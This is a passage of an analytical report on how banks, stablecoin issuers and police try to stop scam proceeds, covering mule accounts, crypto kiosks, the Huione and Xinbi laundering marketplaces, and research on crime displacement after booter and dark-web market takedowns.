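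Banks often discovered the forgeries only when they reviewed the application again. An image search might find the customer's photograph in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. FinCEN recommended live video or audio checks, but noted that criminals could produce synthetic responses to those too. Some applicants claimed to have repeated technical problems during the check, and others used software that sent the bank a recorded video instead of live footage.

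Identity fraud is still growing, but the available figures do not show how much of it involves AI. Cifas recorded more than 63,000 cases of identity fraud involving UK bank accounts in 2025, up 10%, and nearly 130,000 cases across all products in the first half of 2026, up 9%. Biometric Update reports a 455% rise in 2025 for personal instant-access accounts. Cifas describes growing concern about synthetic identities and AI impersonation but does not say how many cases involve them. The US Treasury's March 2026 risk assessment lists AI among the tools criminals use to move money, according to Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026).

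The best-documented recent operation used real people to complete identity checks, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have found nothing wrong. Security Point Break (2026) reports Group-IB's finding that nearly one in seven applications for business accounts at French online finance firms was fraudulent. The networks behind such accounts had targeted more than 40 institutions in six European countries since October 2025. In the scheme, as VPN Central describes it, a person with genuine documents completed the check from a home internet connection, and the fraudsters then took over the account through the bank's app.

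The prices also suggest that AI has not yet made identity checks useless. If a cheap forgery reliably passed them, sellers would struggle to charge $300 or more for a verified account. The price may fall as forgeries improve, so it is worth tracking.

Banks are responding by watching accounts more closely after the identity check. Group-IB linked some accounts to the fraudsters because the first login after the handover came from a cheap Android phone on the same part of a network as the original application. FinCEN's warning signs include groups of similar accounts that seem to act together, and new accounts that send money away as soon as it arrives. These signs can expose a mule whether the identity is forged, borrowed or genuine. A better forgery does not hide them, because the scammer still has to move the money before the victim complains.

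Banks that become good at stopping mule accounts may push the money elsewhere. In the Lloyds data, a single firm received 20% of the value of onward instant transfers. Westmore and Owen found that newer firms, such as digital banks and payment companies, received a disproportionate share of transfers from mules, probably because their controls were weaker. Nearly a fifth of payments out of the mule accounts were debit-card purchases, which checks on bank transfers would miss. Scammers who move money through cryptocurrency may need a mule's bank account only briefly or not at all.

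### Honest customers who lose their accounts

Like chatbot filters and fraud scores, software that detects mule accounts can produce more false alarms than correct ones because its target is rare. BioCatch's figures suggest that only about 0.3% of US accounts are mule accounts. If, for illustration, the software caught 80% of mules and wrongly flagged 1% of other customers, it would flag about four honest customers for every mule, and a bank that closed every flagged account would harm many honest customers.

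A customer who loses an account this way may never learn why. Banks must not reveal suspicious-activity reports, so staff often give no reason for a closure, and the customer cannot correct a mistake without knowing what it was. Judge and Kashyap (2024) note that US anti-money-laundering rules can restrict access to financial services and infringe civil liberties in ways that are often not apparent.

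Closures can also be very hard on people who did not know they were acting as mules. Some of those Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed had lost their accounts and received fraud markers, which are warnings that other firms can see. This made it harder for them to find work and housing. Fear of these consequences discourages people from asking their bank for help. One support organisation reported that recruiters push some mules into drug dealing after their accounts are closed.

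Banks may also drop whole groups of customers because checking each one costs too much. The Global Anticorruption Blog describes financial institutions cutting ties with entire poor countries, which leaves people there with less access to banking.

Operation Choke Point made this a political issue in the United States. The Justice Department began the operation in 2013 for much the same reasons as the campaign against spam. Prosecutors subpoenaed banks and payment processors that served suspected fraudsters. In 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants whose payments it handled.

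However, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included lawful businesses such as gun dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. A bank could avoid trouble by dropping everyone in a listed trade, and lawful businesses complained that they had lost their accounts as a result. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation was over. Banks rarely explain account closures, so it is hard to say how many the operation caused.

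President Trump took up these complaints in an executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The order required regulators to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity, from their guidance, and to look for banks that had refused people because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Under its policy, banks should base their decisions on individual, objective evidence of risk. The Bank Secrecy Act remains in force, so a bank can still close an account that receives money from strangers and empties within minutes.

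On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules on customer due diligence, which the FDIC (2026) says would let banks focus on the greatest threats. Judging customers individually should lead to fewer wrongful account closures than dropping every customer in a given trade, but it takes more staff time. An ordinary account earns a bank very little, so closing a suspicious one may be cheaper than investigating it, even when the customer is probably honest.

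## Controls on turning stolen crypto into cash

Scammers can receive cryptocurrency without a mule's bank account, but most eventually need an off-ramp to turn it into ordinary money. People reported losing $11.366 billion to internet crime involving cryptocurrency in 2025, 54% of the FBI's total for all internet crime, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The average reported loss across the 181,565 crypto complaints was about $62,600.

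Suppose a romance scammer persuades a woman to put $50,000 into a fake investment. She buys USDT, a dollar stablecoin, from an exchange and sends it to an address he gives her. He forwards it to a launderer, who moves it through several more addresses and sells it for cash. The woman's exchange can act before the coins leave her account. Once they leave, the issuer can freeze them, and another exchange can refuse to convert them to cash. Governments can cut the launderer off from banks and other businesses.

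### Exchanges and cash machines

Before an exchange sends coins, its software can check whether the receiving address has already received money from other fraud victims. This can be better evidence than a bank's name check, because a scammer cannot erase earlier payments from the blockchain. However, the scammer can use a new address for each victim. Analysts then have to connect the new address to the old ones by tracing where the money goes next, which may be too late for the first person who pays.

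Chainalysis sells a product, Alterya, that looks for such addresses. Burns Koven told the Senate that it had helped leading exchanges cut fraud by up to 60%. That figure is the best result rather than a typical one, and she did not compare these exchanges with others that did not use Alterya.

Burns Koven says that most customers who receive a correct warning make the payment anyway. The FBI's calls to victims seem to have worked better. Burns Koven also says that US exchanges and banks, unlike UK banks, have no clear legal basis for holding the money of a customer who insists on paying.

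Some victims use a crypto cash machine, or kiosk, instead of an exchange. The scammer tells the victim how much cash to withdraw, where to find a machine and how to scan a code containing the scammer's wallet address. The victim feeds in banknotes and the machine sends cryptocurrency to that address. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving kiosks in 2025, with losses of $389 million, 58% more than in 2024. People over 50 lost more than $302 million of that.

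Kiosk operators can call customers whose payments look like fraud, and some states limit how much a customer can pay in. The average complaint was for about $28,900. With a limit of $1,000 a day, a victim would need 29 days to lose that much through one operator, which would give relatives and bank staff more time to notice. But the scammer can send the victim to a second operator or to an online exchange.

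California has had a $1,000 daily limit on crypto kiosk transactions since 2024. Californians reported $24.0 million in kiosk-related losses in 2025, or about 61 cents per resident, compared with roughly $1.20 in the rest of the country. This is consistent with limits helping, but California may also differ in its number of machines or the age of its population. The average loss per complaint in California was about $24,600, only 16% below the average elsewhere. The FBI's figures include other payments in the same scam, so some of these victims may have sent most of their money another way.

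Kiosks account for about 3% of reported crypto losses, so even a perfect limit on them would not prevent most losses. It could still help older people a great deal, particularly those who are comfortable with cash and would struggle to open an exchange account.

### Freezing a stablecoin

Tether, the company that issues USDT, can add an address to a blacklist in the software that runs the token. The network then rejects any attempt to move the coins at that address. Tether can later cancel them and issue the same number to the authorities. Nobody has this power over bitcoin, so investigators need the owner's secret key or the cooperation of an exchange that controls the coins.

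In June 2025, US prosecutors asked a court for permission to keep 225,364,961 USDT, worth about $225 million. *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes how criminals stole from more than 430 suspected victims and passed the money through a network of accounts and addresses. The Secret Service and FBI traced the money on the blockchain, then froze and seized it.

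Seizures on that scale have been rare. Fortune (2025) reports that a Secret Service team specialising in digital fraud had seized nearly $400 million in cryptocurrency over a decade. That is less than 4% of what people reported losing in 2025 alone. The pace has since increased. The Scam Center Strike Force, which several US agencies formed in November 2025, has seized more than $580 million, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals*. Chainalysis expects its estimate of worldwide crypto scam revenue for 2025 to exceed $17 billion.

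Freezes can reduce what scammers keep even from money that investigators do not find. Anyone who buys stolen USDT risks losing it to a freeze, so buyers want a discount.

### Chinese-language laundering networks

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, or about $44 million a day. Asia Times reports the firm's account of how these networks work.

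Some laundering groups recruit mules, who rent out their accounts at banks or mainstream exchanges. Other groups, known as motorcades, split the money among many accounts and convert it through cash withdrawals, gift cards or in-person meetings. Informal dealers swap crypto for ordinary money without asking for identification. Gambling sites, and services that exchange one cryptocurrency for another, help hide where the money came from.

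These networks now launder more than 10% of the money from romance-investment scams. Large exchanges have been the main destination for scam proceeds, but their share has steadily fallen. Chainalysis suggests this may be because exchanges can freeze funds. If so, freezing has pushed scammers towards launderers they have to pay.

The price of stolen coins gives a rough idea of that cost. Sellers of "Black U", meaning USDT or other crypto from an openly criminal source, sometimes offer it at 10% to 20% below the normal rate. The discount has to cover the buyer's trouble as well as the risk of a freeze. In the earlier example, raising launderers' share from 10% to 20% would reduce the scammer's profit per person approached by about 12%, a moderate loss.

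China's limits on taking money out of the country help keep laundering cheap. Tom Keatinge of the think tank RUSI told Chainalysis that wealthy Chinese people trying to avoid these limits provide much of the money that laundering networks use. For example, a businessman with yuan in Shanghai may want dollars abroad, while a scam gang with USDT abroad wants yuan in China. A launderer can give the USDT to the businessman and his yuan to the gang without a cross-border bank transfer, and earn money from both. Stronger checks at exchanges would not remove the businessman's reason to take part.

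The growth of these networks is hard to measure. Chainalysis estimated that all crypto laundering came to only $10 billion in 2020, but the firm can count just the addresses it has linked to crime. Its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) explains that the firm first estimated that criminals received $24.2 billion in crypto in 2023, then raised this to $46.1 billion a year later. Much of the increase in the estimate came from newly identified groups, including sellers on the marketplace run by Huione.

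### What Huione sold

Huione Group, a financial conglomerate based in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, ran a guarantee marketplace, Huione Guarantee, on Telegram. Its sellers offered money laundering, technology for running scams (including AI tools) and equipment for detaining people, according to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025). The group also owned Huione Pay, a payment company with branches across Cambodia, and a crypto exchange. It issued a stablecoin, USDH, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

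A guarantee marketplace lets criminals trade with strangers. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes the usual process. A seller leaves a security deposit with the marketplace and gets a chat room to advertise in. When a buyer agrees to a deal, the buyer and seller move to a shared room with an administrator. The buyer's payment stays in escrow until the seller has done the work. If the seller cheats, the administrator can compensate the buyer from the deposit.

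At Huione, launderers often deposited 20,000 to 70,000 USDT, while sellers of phishing kits or malware usually deposited a few thousand, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. If a marketplace closed without returning these deposits, the loss would be part of the replacement cost. But Chainalysis's figures imply that the average wallet in the Chinese-language networks received about $9 million in 2025. A deposit of 70,000 USDT would be less than 1% of that, although a launderer keeps only a fraction of the money passing through.

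### How the United States and Telegram acted against Huione

On 1 May 2025, FinCEN proposed cutting Huione off from the US financial system under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury name a foreign institution as a "primary money laundering concern". US institutions would have to refuse Huione correspondent accounts, which foreign banks keep with US banks to make dollar payments. They would also have to take reasonable steps to stop Huione from using another foreign bank's account.

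Telegram removed the channels of Huione Guarantee and a competitor, Xinbi, on 13 May. Huione Guarantee announced that it was closing and directed its sellers to Tudou Guarantee, another marketplace, in which it had bought a 30% stake in December 2024. FinCEN's final rule, issued on 16 October 2025, took effect on 17 November.

Huione's marketplace had already announced its closure when the final rule was issued, so the rule cannot have caused it. The May proposal may have caused the closure by putting pressure on Telegram. Launderers who move USDT between private wallets have little need for correspondent accounts, but Huione's sellers needed Telegram to reach customers. The blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic says its research also contributed to Telegram's decision.

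### Where the sellers went

TRM Labs, another blockchain-analysis firm, published two sets of figures on what happened to the marketplaces.

| Marketplace | Soon after Telegram's ban | By about the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | About $30 million a day, the same as before the ban | Down nearly 100% |
| Tudou | Daily receipts up nearly 70-fold | Activity down about 74% |
| Xinbi | Daily receipts up almost 90% | Daily receipts up nearly 100% |

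Huione's receipts collapsed only later, so the early figures could have suggested that the ban had failed. TRM noted that Huione Guarantee was receiving half its 2024 peak of $60 million a day, but that fall had happened before the ban. Its receipts rose briefly to $40 million a day after the ban, then returned to $30 million. Huione Pay's receipts settled about 10% above their previous level, probably because Tudou had no wallet service and its sellers used Huione Pay instead.

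Tudou's 74% fall is presumably measured from its peak after the ban. If so, Tudou was still receiving about 18 times as much after the fall as before Huione's sellers arrived. It announced its closure in January 2026, after handling more than $12 billion, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*.

Xinbi kept growing, but probably did not replace all of Huione's business. To do so, it would have had to double what it received, from about $30 million a day in May to $60 million a day in December. With steady growth, it would have received about $10 billion over those seven months, more than the $8.9 billion that TRM says it had received in its entire history. Smaller marketplaces took some of the remaining business, and sellers could also have dealt with existing customers directly.

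This helps to explain how Burns Koven could tell the Senate in January 2026 that Huione's marketplace had been "effectively shut down" and also that its sellers had carried on largely uninterrupted. Both can be true because the marketplace provided advertising, escrow and a way to settle disputes, while the sellers laundered the money. The sellers had their own wallets, customers and reputations, and could take these elsewhere. TRM found former Huione sellers using the same wallets on Tudou.

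Chainalysis's $16.1 billion estimate covers the launderers but not the guarantee marketplaces, so a marketplace could disappear without reducing the total.

"Largely uninterrupted" may understate the disruption. Huione tried to move its users to another messaging app, ChatMe, but few followed. Administrators on the replacement platforms complained of overwhelming workloads and warned customers to expect slower, poorer service. Chainalysis still expects a record year for crypto scams. Scams might have taken even more if Huione had stayed open, but no available comparison shows how much.

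### Huione Pay becomes H-Pay

Huione's payment business survived longer by changing its name. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) sets out the evidence. Cambodia's central bank revoked Huione Pay's licence in March 2025, but by June the bank had listed a company called H-Pay as a licensed payment institution. Huione Pay took down its signs, and by November H-Pay's had replaced them at its headquarters and several branches. Staff on a Huione Pay hotline told a journalist to use H-Pay's app. One scam compound required everyone inside to use H-Pay for payments.

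In December 2025, so many customers tried to withdraw their money from the renamed company, H-Pay, that it stopped paying on demand. A notice on its door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". A scammer with savings there may have lost far more than it would cost to find another marketplace. In April 2026, the central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence as well.

In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending its rule to H-Pay and to any "successor entity" that takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. This should be little work for banks. FinCEN estimates that about 129 US institutions would each spend four hours adding H-Pay to their controls, or 516 hours in total. To change its name, Huione had to obtain a licence, replace its signs and persuade customers to trust the new company. It will be harder to recognise the next successor quickly. FinCEN had no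 data on how often one would appear, so it assumed a 50% chance each year.

### Xinbi and the markets that remain

Telegram banned Xinbi on the same day as Huione, but Xinbi soon returned under its original account name. It also prepared for another ban by promoting a separate messaging app, SafeW, and a payment app, XinbiPay. The UK sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026. By September, Xinbi had more than 4,600 sellers and had processed at least $24 billion since 2022, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026).

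The US government then acted against the marketplace, its money and its software suppliers in the same week. On Monday 7 September, a court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels. On Tuesday, Tether froze $52.8 million in 52 wallets. On Wednesday, the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on Xinbi and the developers of SafeW and XinbiPay in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. Sanctions go further than FinCEN's rule on Huione because they block any property within US reach and generally forbid Americans to do business with the target.

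Xinbi's main channel had disappeared by Wednesday. The frozen money equaled only three or four days of the marketplace's average volume, but Xinbi used two of the frozen wallets, holding $12 million, to collect payments from sellers. Losing them could damage trust in its escrow service more than the amount suggests.

Xinbi told its users that it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Its sellers had been taking all their payments in USDT, presumably because so many people accept it, even though coins that are harder to freeze were available. A launderer paid in USDD has to find someone who wants it, or convert it back to USDT and risk a freeze again. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very hard.

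Sellers can also move to smaller markets. Recorded Future tracked one seller, a fraud and laundering group called Tajin, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). Tajin sold its services on Dabai Guarantee from May 2025 to April 2026, then moved to Xinbi around May. Four months later it presumably had to find a new venue. It had bought or sold at least 100 Telegram usernames, so losing an account would have disrupted it little.

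It is unclear how easily other sellers can switch marketplaces as Tajin did. Chainalysis says most sellers advertise on several platforms and do not depend on any one. IntelFusions says the marketplaces allow a seller to use only one at a time, and that Tajin followed this rule. If the marketplaces enforce the rule widely, a closure disrupts sellers more than Chainalysis suggests, because each seller has to register and leave a deposit elsewhere before advertising again.

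### Prince Group

The largest seizure came from Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against its chairman, Chen Zhi, whom prosecutors accuse of overseeing compounds where trafficked workers ran romance-investment scams. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that the department also seized about $15 billion in bitcoin. The Treasury sanctioned the group and its associates over an alleged scam empire that included more than 100 shell companies used for laundering. Chen was arrested in January 2026 and extradited to China. The Treasury sanctioned more people linked to the group in June.

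That one seizure was about 26 times the Strike Force's $580 million and almost as large as Chainalysis's estimate of a year's worldwide scam revenue. Because one case can outweigh all the others, a seizure total is a poor measure of routine enforcement. The $15 billion is the value of the bitcoin when the government acted, which may be very different from the amount victims lost. Victims may not get the bitcoin back, because a court first has to decide who owns it.

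Taking $15 billion from a gang should hurt it far more than freezing one payment, and the case seems to have damaged other businesses too. Chen had used Huione's services, according to TRM, and American Banker links Tudou's closure to his downfall. The arrest may have frightened Tudou's operators into closing it, but Xinbi's users responded by moving faster to SafeW and XinbiPay, which may have left that marketplace better prepared.

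### Why tracing often comes too late

Unlike cash, crypto leaves a record on the blockchain that investigators can use to trace one victim's payment to hundreds of others, even after the suspects have disappeared. In November 2025, London police secured convictions over an investment fraud that had cheated more than 128,000 people in China between 2014 and 2017. They had recovered over 61,000 bitcoin, worth around £5 billion.

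But those victims had waited at least eight years. In late 2025, Black U services completed their largest transactions in 1.6 minutes on average. That is only one step in the laundering, but an investigator needs much longer to identify the address, contact the issuer and obtain a freeze. Tracing therefore works better against groups that keep large sums in cryptocurrency for months or years than against gangs that cash out the same day.

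Guarantee marketplaces can also make stolen money harder to trace. When customers use a marketplace's own wallets, their money mixes with other people's, and transfers inside the system may not appear separately on the blockchain. TRM argues that removing such services makes the remaining launderers easier to follow. The volume figures would not show this benefit of closing Huione, although Xinbi's move to its own payment app would have worked against it.

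Tracing stolen crypto, however accurately, is useless if the trail ends at an exchange that ignores the police. Burns Koven notes that scammers launder most of their money through companies outside the United States, and sees this as a sign that American rules work. It also means American rules alone cannot stop the laundering. Cambodia licensed H-Pay within months of revoking Huione Pay's licence. Huione's crypto exchange was registered in Poland and also with FinCEN, as a money services business, although FinCEN found no sign that it operated in the United States.

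Stablecoins could widen these gaps. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* warns of a legal loophole that could let people outside the United States pay sanctioned groups in stablecoins and escape US enforcement. Enforcement would then depend on whether the issuer chose to freeze the coins.

Nearly all the figures on these markets come from companies that sell tracing software. Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM have the best data, but they benefit if governments and exchanges conclude that they need more of that data. Burns Koven asked Congress to have regulators encourage the use of fraud-prevention technology and named her company's product as an example. Elliptic issued a press release about its part in an FBI action against Huione and has raised $120 million from investors.

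The firms' estimates also differ widely. Chainalysis estimated that Huione's marketplace had processed at least $49 billion by mid-2024, while Elliptic estimated $31 billion over the marketplace's entire existence. They may disagree about which wallets belonged to the marketplace or which transfers to count. TRM's $17.9 billion for Xinbi is about twice the $8.9 billion that marketplace received, apparently because TRM counts the same money when it arrives and again when it leaves. None of these totals measures stolen money. Changes over time in one firm's figures are more useful than comparisons between firms.

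### Freezing without a court order

The main argument for letting a stablecoin issuer freeze coins before a judge approves is speed, because a launderer may move the money many times while prosecutors prepare an application. In the Xinbi case, Tether froze all 52 wallets on the Tuesday, using intelligence that Elliptic had given the Secret Service. Unchained reports that the warrant unsealed the next day covered two of them. The other 50 held about $41 million.

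Xinbi, a criminal marketplace, complained of "arbitrary freezing", but an honest person could have the same complaint. Someone who sells a used car for USDT cannot easily tell whether the buyer got the coins from a scam. If the issuer freezes the seller's address, it locks everything there, including savings unrelated to the car. The seller has had no hearing, may not know what evidence the analytics firm relied on, and may have to argue with a company in another country. A private issuer could also freeze the coins of people a government dislikes for political reasons.

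A court order forces someone to present evidence and gives the owner a way to challenge it, though it does not prevent every mistake. One compromise would be a short emergency freeze that ends automatically unless a court extends it. This would keep most of the advantage of speed against launderers, who need only minutes to move the coins, and the freeze could be short because prosecutors may need only days to show a judge how they traced them. It would work less well when the victims, the issuer and the owner are in different countries and no court clearly has authority.

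Burns Koven proposes letting stablecoin issuers, exchanges and banks temporarily hold payments they suspect are scams, and protecting them from liability when they do. Without that protection, a company might let a suspicious payment through because it fears the customer will sue. But if the protection covers careless mistakes, an innocent recipient, such as someone who sold a car, can't claim compensation for weeks without the money, and the company has little reason to check the evidence before it freezes an address.

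## Where fraud goes after a channel is closed

Freezing coins or closing a marketplace reduces fraud only if criminals don't steal the money another way. Criminologists call this displacement and have studied it for about 50 years, mostly in streets and housing estates. Few studies look at fraud, so the best evidence comes from other online trades, especially websites that sell cyberattacks.

### Kinds of displacement and how to measure them

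Suppose banks tighten their checks on transfers. A gang could respond in several ways, each of which would show up in different data.

| What changes | Example | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The gang stops faking invoices and sells fake investments | Losses by type of scam |
| Target | It approaches pensioners instead of companies | Who the victims are |
| Place | It looks for victims in another country | Losses in countries with and without the checks |
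| Payment type | It asks for cryptocurrency or card payments | All payments by the same victims |
| Offender | It gives up and a new gang takes its place | The accounts, wallets and names that offenders use |

A block can also reduce crime it does not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This happens when offenders overestimate how far the block reaches, or when the remaining opportunities are not worth the effort. A scammer who loses several mule accounts at one bank might avoid a second bank whose checks have not improved.

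To measure either effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the block, usually from a similar place that did not have one. They can then calculate

share that returns = rise elsewhere above the expected level ÷ fall in the blocked channel below the expected level

In an invented example, scam losses by bank transfer fall from £100 million to £60 million after a new check, while losses by card rise from £40 million to £60 million. Half of the fraud seems to have moved to cards. But if both were already growing by 10% a year, transfer losses would have reached £110 million without the check, and card losses £44 million. The check therefore prevented £50 million of transfer losses, and card losses were £16 million higher than expected, so the share that moved is 32%. A negative share means that crime fell elsewhere too.

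A bank that looks only at its own transfers would see fraud fall by £40 million but could not tell whether the criminals had given up or moved to cards.

### Displacement of ordinary crime

Crime moves elsewhere after being blocked less often than most people assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks. Of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations, about 26% found signs that crime had moved elsewhere (displacement), and 27% found signs that crime had also fallen outside the measure's target (diffusion of benefits). When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction.

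That last finding is based on only 13 of the evaluations, because the others lacked the data to compare the two amounts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions.

Displacement is likely to be greater online than offline, because a scammer can try another bank or another country without leaving their desk. Burglars prefer areas they know, and moving elsewhere takes effort and carries unfamiliar risks. In interviews published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them.

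### Attack-for-hire websites

A booter is a website that charges customers, typically $10 to $20 a month, to flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters are useful to study because researchers can count their attacks, both by setting up decoy servers that booters try to use and by collecting the running totals that many booters publish to attract customers.

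In *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), Karami, Park and McCoy tested what happened when booters lost their main way of taking money. For about six weeks in 2014, the researchers used software to monitor the PayPal accounts of 23 fairly stable booters, then reported the accounts to PayPal, which froze balances and looked for more accounts itself. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three, and the share of time that PayPal was unavailable to the booters rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 booters closed. Most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

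The researchers followed the booters for only about seven weeks after the first reports and had no comparison group, so some of the seven closures might have happened anyway. But many booters kept opening PayPal accounts after losing the money in earlier ones. One went through 22 accounts, twice as many as before. Booters would have had little reason to do this if customers had been happy to pay in Bitcoin.

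A leak from vDOS, a large booter, covers a longer period. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analysed the leaked database, which recorded more than $597,000 of income over two years. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), PayPal income in August 2015 was $12,458 below its average for the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, making up about half the loss. vDOS also found other companies to process card payments, and these brought in $18,167 in September. But those companies soon closed its accounts too, and by July 2016 Bitcoin was its only remaining payment method.

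vDOS's monthly revenue fell from more than $42,000 to just over $20,000, and its attacks fell from almost 100,000 a month to almost 60,000. Only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The others may have stopped buying attacks or gone to a competitor, but it is unclear from the leak which they did. If many went to competitors, the 40% fall in vDOS's attacks overstates the benefit to the public.

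One reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that vDOS's owners may have kept more of the $20,000 in Bitcoin than of the earlier $42,000, because PayPal had already been seizing so much of their income. This claim is hard to check, but it concerns the owners' profit and would not change the fall in attacks.

Police have mostly acted against booters by seizing their domain names. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used the trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods well below that level and matched them to events. Because they found the falls before looking for events to explain them, some matches could be coincidences, although the booters' own totals fell at the same times. The table combines their results with those from vDOS and from a later study of larger seizures.

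| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Where the trade went |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal closes vDOS's accounts, 2015 | 40% (vDOS only) | About a year, when the records end | Partly to Bitcoin |
| HackForums bans booter adverts, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | A new forum and private chat channels |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Other booters |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Mainly one surviving booter |
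| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | New and smaller booters |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | None clear | – | Partly to one large booter |

The longest-lasting effect on denial-of-service attacks worldwide came when HackForums, a popular hacking forum, banned advertising for booters, the services that sell these attacks. Customers had used the forum to find and compare booters, so the ban made all of them harder to find, even though it closed none.

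Several smaller booters also disappeared at about the time Webstresser was closed, probably because they had been reselling its attacks, which is an example of diffusion of benefits. But attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% after the closure, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

After the December 2018 seizures, one surviving booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) ended up with about 60% of the market. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter quickly returned under a new domain name.

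Booters also seem to have changed their methods. From March 2019 their own attack totals grew again, while the decoy servers recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, whose attacks do not pass through the decoys. Anyone who relied on the decoys alone would have overestimated how long the seizures worked.

The December 2022 seizures were much larger, and took about half of all working booters offline. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Yet attacks worldwide, after an initial fall, recovered within about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often dip around Christmas.

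The booter trade recovered because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived, and new ones opened. The seizures badly damaged the businesses they hit but did not reduce the trade for long. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, all 11 of the affected booters came back.

Warning customers may have achieved more for the money. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling British people who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed in August, soon after the adverts stopped. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results, so the British campaign may have been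 unusually successful.

### Dark-web markets

Sellers on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations, depend on their reputations much as sellers on guarantee marketplaces do. In July 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, a leading dark-web market, without announcing it. Many users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police were secretly running. About two weeks later the police closed Hansa too and revealed that they had controlled it for 27 days.

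Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied where sellers went after this operation, called Bayonet. In *Lost in the Dream?*, they examined all 220 sellers who joined the forum of a third market, Dream Market, that July and August. They used usernames and encryption keys to trace 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Two-thirds of the 131 had changed neither their username nor their key, so their old customers could easily recognise them.

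Only about 2% of the 220 sellers came from Hansa alone. After Hansa closed, more of the new sellers had no traceable past. The researchers suggest that the police infiltration frightened sellers into abandoning their old identities, along with their reputations and customers. This is plausible, and losing all of that would harm a seller much more than having to move. But Hansa was far smaller than AlphaBay, which could also explain why so few of its sellers appeared. Some of the sellers with no traceable past may also have been new to the trade.

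The study covers only two months and counts sellers instead of sales. It also leaves most of AlphaBay's sellers unaccounted for. The US attorney general put their number at more than 40,000, so the 220 newcomers at Dream Market were equal to less than 1% of them. Others may have quit, gone elsewhere or already had accounts at Dream Market.

In *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues followed 979 seller names across 17 markets for stolen bank details, forged documents and similar goods. Police seized one of the largest markets, DarkMarket, in January 2021. Sellers' moves created 95 links between markets in the month before the seizure and 122 in the month after. One seller told the researchers he had "plenty of backup storefronts already active". Sellers tended to follow routes others had already taken.

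The study did not measure sales, so the increased movement does not show that sellers avoided losses. Earlier research reviewed by Ouellet and colleagues found that transactions fell sharply after a large police operation in 2014 but recovered within a few months.

Market operators may also have learned from closures how to recover. After one police operation, many markets began to verify sellers' identities from other sites, which made it easier for sellers to keep their reputations when they moved. When the drug market Archetyp went offline in June 2025, its sellers were back on forums within hours, according to the Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. They used digital signatures to prove who they were and began moving to two other markets.

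### Whether bank controls have moved fraud

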